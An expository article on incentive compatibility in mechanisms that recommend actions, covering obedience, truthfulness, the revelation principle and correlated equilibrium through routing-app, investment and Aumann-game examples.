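# Obedient, truthful, Bayesian and ex post incentive compatibility in mechanisms that recommend actions

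## How a mechanism that recommends actions works

In economics and game theory, a mechanism is a rule that turns messages from several people into an outcome. In an auction, for example, bidders send bids, and the auctioneer hands over the object and collects the money. Other mechanisms collect private information and then only give each person advice, which that person is free to ignore. A navigation app does this. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) gives the example of rent-setting software that combined confidential data from competing landlords and recommended rents to them.

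A mechanism that recommends actions works only if people report honestly and then follow its recommendations. Incentive compatibility is the general name for the conditions under which doing both is in each person's interest. Economists write these conditions as inequalities between expected payoffs, based on a model of who knows what, who moves when, and what each person could do instead.

### A routing app with two drivers

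Rogers and Roth (2013), in *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games*, compare a mechanism that recommends actions to a GPS device. Drivers may tell it where they are going, and they can lie. It suggests a route but can't check their destination or make them follow the route.

Two drivers leave the same suburb at the same time. Each is going to either the airport or the market and knows only their own destination. They can reach either place by a motorway or a back road. The motorway takes 20 minutes if one driver uses it and 40 minutes if both do. The back road takes 25 minutes to the market and 35 to the airport, whether one or both drivers use it.

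The drivers are the players. Player i's type t_i is whatever the player privately knows, such as a cost, a taste or a piece of evidence. Here it is the driver's destination. The type profile t lists all players' types. The action a_i is the road player i takes, and a lists everyone's actions. The payoff u_i(a, t, ω) measures how well player i fares, which here is the negative of the travel time. The state of the world ω could include an accident on the motorway, for example, but it is fixed in this example. The prior p is the probability distribution over types and states from which players form their beliefs. Suppose each driver is equally likely to be going to either place, independently of the other.

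The app is the mediator, the person or program that collects reports and sends each player a private, non-binding recommendation. Its rule μ(a | t, ω) gives the probability of recommending the action profile a when the players report types t and the state is ω. A mediator that has only the reports uses a rule μ(a | t). The mechanism is direct if the only messages are the players' reports of their types and the mediator's recommended actions.

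Suppose the designer wants to minimize total driving time. The back road takes an airport driver 15 minutes longer than an empty motorway, and a market driver only 5 minutes longer. The app always sends the two drivers by different roads. When their reports differ, it therefore gives the motorway to the driver who reports going to the airport. When their reports agree, it tosses a coin to decide who gets the motorway.

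Before anyone reports, the mediator commits to the rule μ, and the players know it. The order of events then follows the model in Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024), in *Interacting mechanisms*:

1. Chance draws the types and the state from the prior, and each player learns their own type.
2. Each player privately sends the mediator a report, true or false.
3. The mediator draws an action profile from μ and privately tells each player their own part of it.
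4. The players choose their actions simultaneously.
5. Actions, types and state together determine the payoffs.

### Strategies and the three ways to deviate

A player makes a choice twice, at step 2 and at step 4, so a strategy is a pair. The reporting rule assigns a report to each type. The action rule assigns an action to each combination of type, report and recommendation. The honest-obedient strategy is to report the true type and then take the recommended action. A player can depart from it in three ways:

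- lie, by reporting a false type t_i' and then following the recommendation;
- disobey, by reporting the true type and then applying a rule δ that turns recommendations into other actions;
- do both, which is a double deviation.

One formula covers all of these. If everyone else is honest and obedient, a player of type t_i who reports t_i' and applies δ expects

U_i(t_i', δ | t_i) = Σ p(t_-i, ω | t_i) · μ(a | t_i', t_-i, ω) · u_i(δ(a_i), a_-i, t, ω),

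where t_-i and a_-i are the other players' types and actions, and the sum runs over t_-i, ω and a. The false type appears only inside μ. A lie changes what the mediator recommends, while the payoff still depends on where the driver is really going. Forges and colleagues use the same expression for a mediator without outside information, with π for μ, d for a and r for the report.

With two possible reports and two roads, a driver of a given type has eight plans, since there are four ways of turning two recommendations into two roads. The number grows fast: three destinations and four routes already give 3 × 4⁴ = 768. For a driver who is going to the market, and whose counterpart is honest and obedient, the eight plans lead to these expected travel times in minutes:

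| What the driver does with the recommendation | After reporting "market" (true) | After reporting "airport" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it | 23.75 | 21.25 |
| Takes the back road regardless | 25 | 25 |
| Takes the motorway regardless | 35 | 25 |
| Takes the road it did not recommend | 36.25 | 28.75 |

An honest market driver gets the motorway with probability 1/4, when the other driver is also going to the market and the coin toss favours the honest driver. The expected time is ¼ · 20 + ¾ · 25 = 23.75 minutes. Claiming to be bound for the airport raises the probability to 3/4 and cuts the expected time by two and a half minutes. After either report, the driver cannot save time by disobeying, because the other driver is always on the road that the app did not recommend. The designer's plan therefore fails only because a market driver gains by lying about the destination.

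The lie helps the driver who tells it because it also changes the advice to the other driver, who is no longer sent onto the motorway. Rogers and Roth warn of the same effect in large road networks. A single false report can change the suggestions to everybody, so an app may not be safe from lies even if it computes routes from which no driver would want to switch, given everyone else's routes. That property protects only against a change in one driver's route while all the others stay the same.

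When drivers choose routes on a real map, the double deviation, lying and then disobeying, is often the natural one. In *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2015), the mediator suggests a route between the reported start and destination, so a driver who lies and then obeys usually arrives at the wrong place. The paper models a deviation as a false report together with an arbitrary function of the suggested route. Drivers can also opt out, which the paper models as an empty report followed by a route of the driver's own choosing.

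### What a player knows when comparing strategies

At step 2, which economists call the interim stage, a player knows only their own type. The player has to average over everything else, and the figures in the table are such averages.

After step 3 the player knows more. A market driver who has reported honestly and hears "back road" can infer that the other driver is bound for the airport with probability 2/3, because an airport report from the other driver always produces that advice and a market report produces it half the time. The formula already accounts for such inferences because δ lets the player plan a different response to each recommendation. If the honest-obedient strategy is the player's best plan at the interim stage, an honest player has no reason to disobey any recommendation that can arrive. Gerardi and Myerson (2005) make this point in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian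 Games with Communication* and add that it does not extend to players who have lied, who may well prefer to disobey.

The third way to check a player's incentives is ex post, by supposing that the player knows all types and checking whether they would still have chosen the same strategy. Against an airport driver, a market driver expects a trip of 25 minutes from honesty and 22.5 from the lie. Against another market driver, they expect 22.5 and 20. Lying saves 2.5 minutes in both cases, so beliefs about the other driver do not matter. When honesty and obedience do best in every such comparison, the designer does not need a prior. Rogers and Roth obtain this property for large congestion games, up to an error that vanishes as the game grows.

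A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, each a best reply to the others. A Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game with private information, in which each type of each player does as well as possible on average, given that type's beliefs.

Without the app, the two drivers have a Bayesian equilibrium in which airport drivers take the motorway and market drivers take the back road. An airport driver then expects a trip of 30 minutes and would need 35 by the back road. A market driver needs 25 minutes and would expect 30 on the motorway. With the app, there is no equilibrium in which both types report honestly and obey. There is instead an equilibrium in which everybody reports "airport", the app always tosses its coin, and both drivers follow the advice. Airport drivers now expect 27.5 minutes and market drivers 22.5, so both types gain from the app even though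 the reports no longer reveal a driver's type.

### The revelation principle

A designer need not ask for types or recommend actions. An app could ask drivers how much of a hurry they are in, or reply with a traffic forecast instead of a road. The revelation principle lets the designer find the best mechanism without searching through every possible set of questions and answers. For any one-round mechanism and any Bayesian equilibrium of it, there is a direct mechanism in which honesty and obedience form a Bayesian equilibrium and every type profile leads to the same actions with the same probabilities as in the original equilibrium.

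The proof is by construction. In the original equilibrium, player j of type t_j sends a message ρ_j(t_j), receives a reply m_j and takes an action σ_j(t_j, m_j). Players may lie in their messages and act against the advice they receive. The new mediator asks all players for their types, computes the message that each reported type would have sent, and feeds these messages into the original mechanism. It then uses the replies to compute the action that each player would have taken, and recommends that action. If a player randomised in the original equilibrium, the mediator randomises for them.

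Now suppose that player i, of type t_i, could gain in the new mechanism by reporting t_i' and applying δ to the recommendation. Player i could then have made the same gain in the old mechanism by sending the message ρ_i(t_i'), working out from the reply m_i what type t_i' would have done, and applying δ to that action. The other players behave identically in both cases, so the payoffs are equal. But the old strategies formed an equilibrium, so no such gain existed. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, writes that "nobody can gain by lying to himself or disobeying his own optimal strategy". If anything, the new mechanism offers less room to deviate, because the player sees only an action instead of the whole reply.

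For the two drivers, the construction gives an app that asks for destinations, treats every answer as "airport" and tosses a coin. Honest reporting is now a best reply because the report has no effect. The outcome is the same one that lying produced under the designer's original plan, so the principle does not make that plan work.

The converse follows directly, because an incentive compatible direct mechanism is itself a mechanism with an equilibrium. Forges and colleagues therefore state that the set of outcomes of all equilibria of all one-round mechanisms equals the set of incentive compatible direct mechanisms. With finitely many types and actions, finitely many linear inequalities describe the second set, so the designer can find the best mechanism by linear programming.

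According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium in the following years. Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, considered a principal who has their own goals and cannot control some of the agents' actions, and so added the requirement of obedience. Forges (1986), in *An approach to communication equilibria*, and Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, developed the version with a neutral mediator, which game theorists now call communication equilibrium.

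### What the principle assumes

The construction works only if the mediator can commit to playing each player's old strategy on that player's behalf. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call this commitment the key to the whole result. For example, the coin-tossing app learns both true destinations. If it used them to give the motorway to the airport driver, market drivers would foresee this and go back to lying. The same notes point out that the principle fails when one person deals at once with several designers who each control part of the outcome.

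The principle also lets the designer choose the equilibrium. Honesty and obedience form one equilibrium of the coin-tossing app, but in another the drivers ignore the app and choose roads by destination, as they did before it existed, and each type's trip takes two and a half minutes longer. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) considers criteria that vary continuously with the set of equilibrium payoffs. It proves that direct mechanisms are sufficient in every environment only if the designer judges each mechanism by their favourite equilibrium. A designer with any other such criterion will sometimes do better with a richer set of messages. Whitmeyer's companion paper, *What it is to Obey*, reaches the same conclusion for recommendations under uncertainty about the state, and attributes it to the information players lose when a bare recommendation replaces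 a fuller message. The problem nearly disappears if the designer can use payments freely, types are independent, values are private and payoffs are linear in money, but many mechanisms that recommend actions cannot include payments.

The construction also requires the mediator to know the players' strategies, which generally depend on the prior. Whitmeyer shows that if the designer knows only a set of possible priors, the principle holds in general only when all the priors in the set give each type the same beliefs about the others. With two or more players who each have at least two types, meeting this condition amounts to knowing the prior.

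Messages must be unrestricted and private. A player must be able to report any type, so an app that offers fewer categories than there are relevant destinations does not qualify as a direct mechanism. Myerson's 2007 lecture gives an example of why privacy matters. A seller values an object at $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at $100 or $20. Each player's two values are equally likely, and the players' values are independent. Under the mediator's plan, a seller with value $0 expects $33.33 from honesty and the same from claiming $80, so honesty is a best reply. If the seller first overhears that the buyer has reported $100, the seller expects $50 from honesty but about $66.67 from the lie, which gives a 5/6 chance of selling at $80.

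Finally, the principle relies on Bayesian equilibrium, which places no demands on behaviour after events of probability zero. Gerardi and Myerson give an example with two players in which one combination of types is impossible. If player 2 lies in a certain way, player 1 may receive a recommendation that could not occur if both were honest, and obeying it hurts them both. Player 2 expects 0.5 from either honesty or the lie, so has no reason to lie. But a sensible player 1 would ignore that recommendation, which would raise player 2's expected payoff from lying to 1.5. The direct mechanism therefore fails under sequential equilibrium, a stricter notion that requires reasonable choices even after such surprises. In a second example, they show that allowing messages beyond the list of types can make new outcomes possible. The difficulty cannot arise in one round if every combination of types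 has positive probability, but over several rounds the principle can fail under sequential equilibrium even then.

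## Which incentive conditions apply to which mechanism

The incentive conditions a mechanism must meet depend first on whether players can lie about their types and whether they can disobey its recommendations. Players can lie only if the mechanism relies on their reports instead of already having their types, and they can disobey only if they choose their own actions instead of the mechanism carrying them out.

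The expected payoff U_i(t_i', δ | t_i) of a player of type t_i who reports t_i' and applies δ is enough to write down all the conditions. Let id stand for the rule of taking whatever action the mediator recommends. For every player i and every type t_i:

- Obedience: U_i(t_i, id | t_i) ≥ U_i(t_i, δ | t_i) for every δ.
- Truthfulness: U_i(t_i, id | t_i) ≥ U_i(t_i', id | t_i) for every t_i'.
- Bayesian incentive compatibility: U_i(t_i, id | t_i) ≥ U_i(t_i', δ | t_i) for every t_i' and every δ.

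For a driver with two possible destinations and two roads, obedience rules out three alternative plans and truthfulness rules out one. Bayesian incentive compatibility rules out those four and the three double deviations, which combine misreporting with disobedience.

### The four combinations of knowledge and control

Suppose the routing app can read each driver's destination from an airline booking or a delivery order. The app then knows the drivers' types, but the drivers still choose their own routes, so the designer only needs to satisfy obedience. Giving the motorway to the airport driver failed when market drivers could lie about their destination, but it works now because neither driver can save time by disobeying. This plan saves the two drivers a combined 2.5 minutes on average compared with ignoring destinations and tossing a coin.

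Now suppose that the app has to ask for destinations, but gates at the start of both roads admit only drivers assigned to that road. Types are private but actions are enforced, so the designer needs only truthfulness. The original plan still fails because market drivers gain by lying, but the gates make other plans possible. For example, the app could keep the motorway clear for ambulances by sending both drivers by the back road whatever they report. Nobody gains from lying because the reports have no effect, but without the gates either driver would switch to the empty motorway and save 5 or 15 minutes.

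If types are private and agents choose their own actions, as in the original example, the designer needs truthfulness, obedience and protection against double deviations. Checking truthfulness and obedience separately is not enough in general, because Bayesian incentive compatibility implies both but does not follow from them (Bergemann and Morris 2019, *Information Design*).

A company that routes its own driverless vans knows the destinations and controls the vehicles, so it has no incentive conditions to meet and can compute the fastest plan.

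Economists call the problem of hidden types adverse selection and the problem of hidden actions moral hazard. Many mechanisms involve both. Myerson's 1982 model allows a principal to enforce some actions and only recommend others, and δ then applies only to the recommended actions. An auctioneer controls who gets the object and what they pay, but usually can't force anyone to take part. Bergemann and Morris count participation as an action that the players control.

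Here, "knowing" a type or a state means only that the recommendation can depend on it. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a doctor who doesn't know a patient's condition but can choose a test whose result depends on it.

### An omniscient designer, and one who has to ask

The mediator may also have information about the state ω that the players lack, such as a report of an accident. Bergemann and Morris, who write θ for the state and σ for the mechanism, distinguish three kinds of designer with this information. All three can condition recommendations on the state. An omniscient designer can also condition them on everybody's types, a designer with elicitation has to ask for the types, and a designer without elicitation cannot ask.

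Their main example has a single player, a firm that decides whether to invest. Investing pays −1 in a bad state and x in a good one, not investing pays 0, and the two states are equally likely. A government wants the firm to invest in both states. It can't pay the firm, but it can commit to a rule for advising it. If x = 0.9 and the firm has no information of its own, the government can recommend investing with probability 1 in the good state and 0.9 in the bad state. The firm is then just willing to follow a recommendation to invest.

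Suppose instead that the firm has a private signal about the state, which is correct with probability 0.7. An omniscient government can tell a firm with a good signal to invest in every case, because that firm expects 0.7 · 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.33 from investing. A firm with a bad signal will obey only if the government recommends investment in at most about 39% of bad states, assuming it always recommends it in good ones. Averaged over the two signals, the firm invests in 57% of bad states, so the government has less influence when the firm is better informed.

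If the government has to ask for the signal, this rule fails because a firm with a good signal can claim to have a bad one and receive the more accurate advice, which raises its expected payoff from 0.33 to about 0.51. The government's best option is then to give both types the advice it designed for the pessimistic type, and investment in the bad state falls to 39%.

Bergemann and Morris call any obedient rule available to an omniscient designer a Bayes correlated equilibrium. If there is only one possible state and each player has only one type, it reduces to Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium. If there is only one player, who has no private information, finding the designer's favourite rule is the problem economists call Bayesian persuasion. In their slides *Static Information Design* (2016), Bergemann and Morris describe information design as Myerson's games with communication, without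 the truth-telling constraints and with a designer who has information.

If that information comes from an interested party who could misreport it, that party is another player with a type. *Informed communication equilibrium* (Koessler and Skreta, 2026) studies a principal, such as a platform operator, who has private information and chooses the mechanism after learning it. The mechanism collects a report from the principal too, so the equilibrium definition includes an inequality ensuring that the principal can't gain by lying. The paper contrasts this with information design, where the mechanism works directly on verifiable information.

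### When the mediator cannot ask

A designer who does not elicit players' types can still tailor advice to them by sending each player a list with one action for each type the player might have. The player looks up their own type and takes that action. The incentive condition is again obedience, but it is harder to satisfy because players see the whole list and may learn something from the actions recommended for other types.

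In the investment example, the government loses nothing by being unable to ask the firm about its signal, because its best rule already gives both types the same advice. Bergemann and Morris show that this depends on the example having one player, two states and two actions. If the firm can also make a small investment, which loses less in the bad state and gains less in the good one, the lists of recommendations for each type reveal too much. A firm with a good signal may obey the advice to invest if it hears only that advice, but it may prefer the small investment if it can see that the same list tells a firm with a bad signal not to invest.

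Milchtaich's *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games* (2014) gives a numerical example of this kind of leak. A player of a certain type should take action L only if the probability that the opponent is of type +1 is at most 2/3. The prior probability is 1/2, and a recommendation to take L raises it to 0.6. If the mediator instead sends a list with an independently drawn recommendation for each of the player's two possible types, and both are L, the probability rises to almost 0.7 and the player no longer wants to obey. Milchtaich found by computer that no messages unaffected by the receiver's own type could produce the intended distribution of actions.

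Having several players adds a further obstacle, because one player's list can't depend on another player's type. The designer's plan for the routing app gives the motorway to the airport driver whenever the destinations differ. To do this with lists, the app must put "motorway" on the airport line of both drivers' lists. But then two airport drivers would both take the motorway, when the plan was to toss a coin between them. No lists, random or not, can produce the plan. The coin-tossing app can use lists, by sending one driver a list with "motorway" on both lines and the other a list with "back road" on both. Bergemann and Morris call a rule that lists can produce "publicly feasible", even though each player receives their list in private.

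### Forges's names for the solutions

Game theorists had already named the corresponding solutions for a mediator who knows nothing about the state beyond what the types reveal. Bergemann and Morris match their three cases to the terms in *Five Legitimate Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information* (Forges, 1993):

- A Bayesian solution is an obedient rule for a mediator who knows the types.
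- A communication equilibrium is a Bayesian incentive compatible rule for a mediator who has to ask for them.
- A strategic form correlated equilibrium is a rule that a mediator can carry out with lists that the players want to obey.

The other two definitions restrict what recommendations may reveal. In a belief invariant Bayesian solution, players want to obey and learn nothing about the others' types from their recommendations. The plan that favours airport drivers violates this, because a market driver who is told to take the back road gets a hint that the other driver is going to the airport. In an agent normal form correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a list for each player, with one recommendation for each type the player could have, but shows them only the one for their true type. Bergemann and Morris see no natural interpretation of either concept as information design.

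Every strategic form correlated equilibrium satisfies the other four definitions, and anything that satisfies any of the five is a Bayesian solution. Every agent normal form correlated equilibrium is also belief invariant. No other inclusions hold in general. The coin-tossing app satisfies all five definitions, but the plan that favours airport drivers is only a Bayesian solution. Forges re-examined some of the 1993 paper's definitions in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (2006) after finding a mistake.

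### Three meanings of "Bayesian incentive compatible"

In the theory of auctions and collective decisions, "Bayesian incentive compatible" usually means that each agent does best on average by reporting honestly if everyone else does. The mechanism chooses the outcome, so agents have no recommendations to obey. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, start from the concern that an agent "may find it advantageous to distort the information he reveals".

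Myerson's condition also covers actions. Forges and colleagues restate it as requiring that each agent find it optimal "to report his type truthfully and follow his recommended action obediently" when the others do the same. Their inequality also rules out double deviations.

A third meaning comes from research on persuading users to try new options. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) models people who arrive one after another and choose among actions with unknown rewards. A planner wants some of them to experiment for the benefit of those who come later, while each person wants only the best action for themselves. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) calls the planner's algorithm Bayesian incentive compatible if "each agent's Bayesian expected reward is maximized by the recommended action". This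 condition covers only obedience, since users in the paper's basic model have no private information to report. When the paper lets users differ in tastes or demographics, it assumes that the planner sees these characteristics before making a recommendation.

The third meaning can mislead anyone who applies such an algorithm to users with private information. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example with two actions. The reward of action 1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and the reward of action 2 is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Each reward is drawn once and stays the same for everyone. The first user takes action 1, which has the higher mean. The planner could then recommend action 2 to the second user whenever the reward of action 1 was below 0.8. Even then, a second user who knows nothing about that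 reward would obey, because the average reward of action 1 in those cases is only 0.4, which equals the mean of action 2.

Now suppose that each user has seen all past results with probability 1/2. If the planner knows which users have seen them, it can recommend to those users whatever they would choose anyway and experiment with the rest. If it doesn't know, it can't safely recommend action 2 after action 1 has yielded, say, 0.6, because an informed user would refuse. Action 1 is the only recommendation every user would follow, so the planner never learns whether action 2 yields 1. Chakarov and colleagues drop the obedience requirement and assume only that users avoid actions that are clearly inferior given what they know. They show that a planner who sends richer messages can still learn enough in this example.

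The deviations in a paper's inequality show which meaning of incentive compatibility it uses. The condition is truthfulness if only the report changes, obedience if only the action changes, and Myerson's condition if both can change at once. "Correlated equilibrium" is also ambiguous in games with private information. Milchtaich uses it for mechanisms whose messages depend on the players' true types, and reserves "communication equilibrium" for those that rely on reports.

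| Setting | Condition | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Known types, enforced actions | None | Ordinary optimization |
| Private types, enforced actions | Truthfulness | Bayesian incentive compatibility, in auction theory |
| No private types and no uncertain state, free actions | Obedience | Correlated equilibrium |
| Known types, free actions, mediator without further information | Obedience | Bayesian solution |
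| Known types, free actions, mediator with information about the state | Obedience | Bayes correlated equilibrium; Bayesian persuasion if there is one uninformed player |
| Successive users without private information, free actions, planner who learns from earlier users | Obedience in every round | Bayesian incentive compatibility, in research on exploration |
| Private types that players report, free actions, mediator without further information | Truthfulness, obedience and no profitable double deviation | Communication equilibrium; Bayesian incentive compatibility, in Myerson's sense |
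| Private types that players report, free actions, mediator with information about the state | Truthfulness, obedience and no profitable double deviation | Information design with elicitation |
| Private types without reports, free actions, mediator without further information | Obedience to a list with one action per type | Strategic form correlated equilibrium |
| Private types without reports, free actions, mediator with information about the state | Obedience to a list with one action per type | Information design without elicitation |

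## Obedience: when following the recommendation is best

Obedience requires that honest players cannot gain by taking actions other than those recommended. Economists write the condition either for a player who has not yet heard the recommendation or for one who has.

### Before and after the recommendation

The first form is the inequality from the previous section:

U_i(t_i, id | t_i) ≥ U_i(t_i, δ | t_i) for every type t_i and every rule δ.

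After hearing the recommendation a_i, the player only has to compare it with each single alternative a_i'. The relevant quantity is

D_i(a_i, a_i' | t_i) = Σ p(t_-i, ω | t_i) · μ(a_i, a_-i | t, ω) · [u_i(a_i, a_-i, t, ω) − u_i(a_i', a_-i, t, ω)],

where the sum runs over t_-i, ω and a_-i, while a_i stays fixed. It equals the player's expected loss from switching to a_i', multiplied by the probability that the mediator recommends a_i. Hu and Ferguson (2026), in *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, call the version for route recommendations the obedience slack. In its second form, obedience means that D_i(a_i, a_i' | t_i) ≥ 0 for every type t_i and every pair of actions a_i and a_i'.

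The two forms are equivalent because the total loss from a rule δ is the sum of its losses after each recommendation:

U_i(t_i, id | t_i) − U_i(t_i, δ | t_i) = Σ D_i(a_i, δ(a_i) | t_i), summed over a_i.

If every slack is non-negative, so is the sum, and no rule beats obedience. If one slack D_i(a_i, a_i' | t_i) is negative, the rule that replaces a_i with a_i' and obeys every other recommendation beats obedience, because all the other terms are zero. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, proves the same equivalence for games without private information. The second form is much shorter to check. With four routes, each type of driver has 255 rules other than obedience, but only 12 pairs of a recommended route and an alternative.

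In the first form, δ must be free to respond differently to different recommendations. Suppose one of three roads is clear, and each is equally likely to be the clear one. An app recommends the clear road 40% of the time and otherwise recommends the road numbered one higher, or road 1 if road 3 is clear. A driver who obeys finds the clear road 40% of the time, and one who always takes the same road finds it a third of the time. But a driver who always takes the road before the recommended one, counting road 3 as the road before road 1, finds the clear road 60% of the time, so the app's advice is not obedient.

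*The Power of Signaling* (2020) describes work on recommender systems that uses the weaker condition, under which a player can only always obey or always take one fixed action. This is appropriate if users must decide whether to delegate the choice before they hear the recommendation. With only two actions, the weaker condition is equivalent to obedience, because disobeying just one of the two recommendations means always taking the same action.

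### A recommendation is also evidence

A recommendation can change what a player believes about the state, the others' types and the advice the others received. By Bayes' rule, a player of type t_i who hears a_i believes in a particular combination of t_-i, ω and a_-i with probability

p(t_-i, ω | t_i) · μ(a_i, a_-i | t, ω) / P(a_i | t_i),

where P(a_i | t_i) is the total probability that an honest player of this type hears a_i. The player uses these probabilities to evaluate both obedience and disobedience, because choosing a different action does not change what the recommendation revealed. The denominator is therefore the same on both sides of the comparison. Multiplying by it gives the slack, so a designer can check obedience without computing anyone's updated beliefs.

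In the investment example, the government advises the uninformed firm to invest in every good state and in 90% of bad ones. Hearing "invest" raises the firm's probability of the good state from 50% to 1/1.9, or about 52.6%, which is just enough for the firm to break even. If the firm hears "don't invest", it knows that the state is bad.

### Correlated equilibrium in Aumann's game

If there is only one possible state and each player has only one type, a mechanism is simply a probability distribution μ(a) over action profiles. It is a correlated equilibrium if it satisfies obedience, which now reads

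Σ μ(a_i, a_-i) · [u_i(a_i, a_-i) − u_i(a_i', a_-i)] ≥ 0 for every player i and all actions a_i and a_i',

where the sum runs over a_-i. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which a player's own recommendation carries no news about the others. Aumann's 1987 paper shows that the concept does not need a mediator. If players share a prior and each maximizes their expected payoff given what they know, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium.

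Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, bases an example on a game from Aumann's original 1974 paper. Player 1 chooses between x1 and y1, and player 2 between x2 and y2. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | x2 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| y1 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. Two are (x1, x2), which favours player 1, and (y1, y2), which favours player 2. In the third, each player independently picks each action with probability 1/2. Each player then expects a payoff of 2.5 from either action, and the payoffs are (0, 0) a quarter of the time.

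The players can avoid that outcome by tossing a coin in public and playing (x1, x2) after heads and (y1, y2) after tails. Neither gains by departing from the plan alone, and each has an expected payoff of 3. Both would prefer (4, 4), but an agreement to play for it would not hold, because player 1 could get 5 by switching to x1 and player 2 could get 5 by switching to y2.

A mediator can make some use of (4, 4). Suppose the mediator draws (x1, x2), (y1, x2) and (y1, y2) with probability 1/3 each and privately tells each player their own part. If both obey, each expects (5 + 4 + 1)/3 = 10/3, or about 3.33. The table checks each recommendation, assuming that the other player obeys:

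| Player and recommendation | What the other player heard | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hears x1 | x2 for certain | 5 | 4 |
| Player 1 hears y1 | x2 or y2, equally likely | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Player 2 hears x2 | x1 or y1, equally likely | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Player 2 hears y2 | y1 for certain | 5 | 4 |

No player gains by switching, so the plan is a correlated equilibrium. It also satisfies the first form of obedience. Player 1 expects 10/3 from obeying or from always playing x1, and 3 from always playing y1 or from always doing the opposite of the advice.

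No mediator can give the two players more than 20/3 in total. Player 1 will obey y1 only if the mediator recommends (y1, y2) at least as often as (y1, x2). Player 2 will obey x2 only if the mediator recommends (x1, x2) at least as often as (y1, x2). The probability of (y1, x2) therefore cannot exceed 1/3. The players' combined payoff is 8 at (y1, x2), 6 at each of the two pure equilibria, and 0 at (x1, y2), so their expected total is at most 6 + 2 · ⅓ = 20/3. *Correlated Strategies and Correlated Equilibrium* (Narahari, 2012) obtains the same answer by linear programming.

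Two of the four recommendations leave the player indifferent between obeying and disobeying, which the definition allows. A mediator who wants obedience to be strictly better can recommend (y1, x2) with probability 0.30 and each of the other two profiles with probability 0.35. This lowers the expected payoffs only slightly, to 3.30.

Huang, Kline and Man (2025), in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, consider a mediator who makes mistakes. They require the recommended actions to stay optimal under at least one pattern of small errors that gives every profile some chance of being drawn. The plan with equal thirds meets this requirement, because the mediator could occasionally draw from the mixed equilibrium instead without giving anyone a reason to disobey. But the plan does not survive every pattern of errors, since both players want to disobey if the mediator draws (y1, x2) even slightly too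 often.

Obedience also does not guarantee that the players will obey, because it only requires that following the advice be best for each player when everyone else follows it. Suppose both players always do the opposite of what the mediator recommends. On hearing x1, player 1 expects player 2 to play y2 and so prefers y1. On hearing y1, player 1 is indifferent and may as well play x1. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so disobedience is also an equilibrium, and it gives each player only 2. Whitmeyer describes an earlier example, by Ray in 2002, in which both are equilibria of the same mechanism.

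### Why each player hears only their own part

Suppose the mediator announces the whole profile to both players. After (x1, x2) or (y1, y2), they still obey. After (y1, x2), player 1 knows that player 2 will play x2 and switches to x1, while player 2 switches to y2. The plan fails a third of the time even though the mediator draws the profiles with the same probabilities as before.

When player 1 hears only y1, switching to x1 gains 1 if player 2 heard x2 and loses 1 if player 2 heard y2. These are equally likely, so the gain and loss cancel and player 1's slack for y1 is zero. Announcing the whole profile splits this one inequality into two, and the one for (y1, x2) fails. A publicly announced profile is obedient only if it is a Nash equilibrium. With public messages, the players' average total payoff therefore cannot exceed the 6 they get from the coin toss.

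Bergemann and Morris observe that giving players extra information adds obedience constraints, so a designer who can choose the equilibrium never benefits from telling them more than they need to make their choices. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) focuses on private signals sent to drivers' devices because earlier work had found public information, such as road signs, to be inefficient.

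Public advice does no harm when players want to act alike. Bergemann and Morris extend the investment example to two firms. Suppose each firm gains 0.55 by investing in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one, and the government wants as much investment as possible. If the firms do not affect each other, each will follow a rule that recommends investing in up to 55% of bad states. If each firm earns an extra 0.1 when both invest, the best rule gives both the same advice, and the share rises to about 72%. If each instead loses 0.05 when both invest, the best rule never tells both to invest in a bad state. Each firm then invests in 50% of bad states, compared with about 48% if both always got the same advice.

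Extra information can also remove bad equilibria. In an example from Whitmeyer, the designer wants each of two agents to take a target action. One agent prefers their target whatever the other does. The other agent wants to take their target if the first agent does and to avoid it otherwise. If the mediator only recommends the targets, neither agent knows which role they have, and both avoiding their targets is a second equilibrium. If the mediator also reveals the roles, obedience is the only equilibrium.

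### Advice from a data seller

The mediator in Aumann's game knows nothing useful that the players don't know. Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues (2022), in *Selling Information in Competitive Environments*, study a seller who has useful information that the players lack. For example, an online platform may know what each consumer wants and sell this information to competing merchants. In the paper, θ is the state and σ is the mechanism.

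There are two states, 0 and 1, which stand for the product that a consumer prefers. Each of n merchants offers product 0 or product 1. Merchant i's type is a profit margin v_i, which only that merchant knows, and the payoff is v_i · π_i. The downstream payoff π_i describes what happens in the market after the merchants receive their advice:

π_i(a, ω) = 1{a_i = ω} − α/(n − 1) · Σ 1{a_j = ω}, summed over the competitors j.

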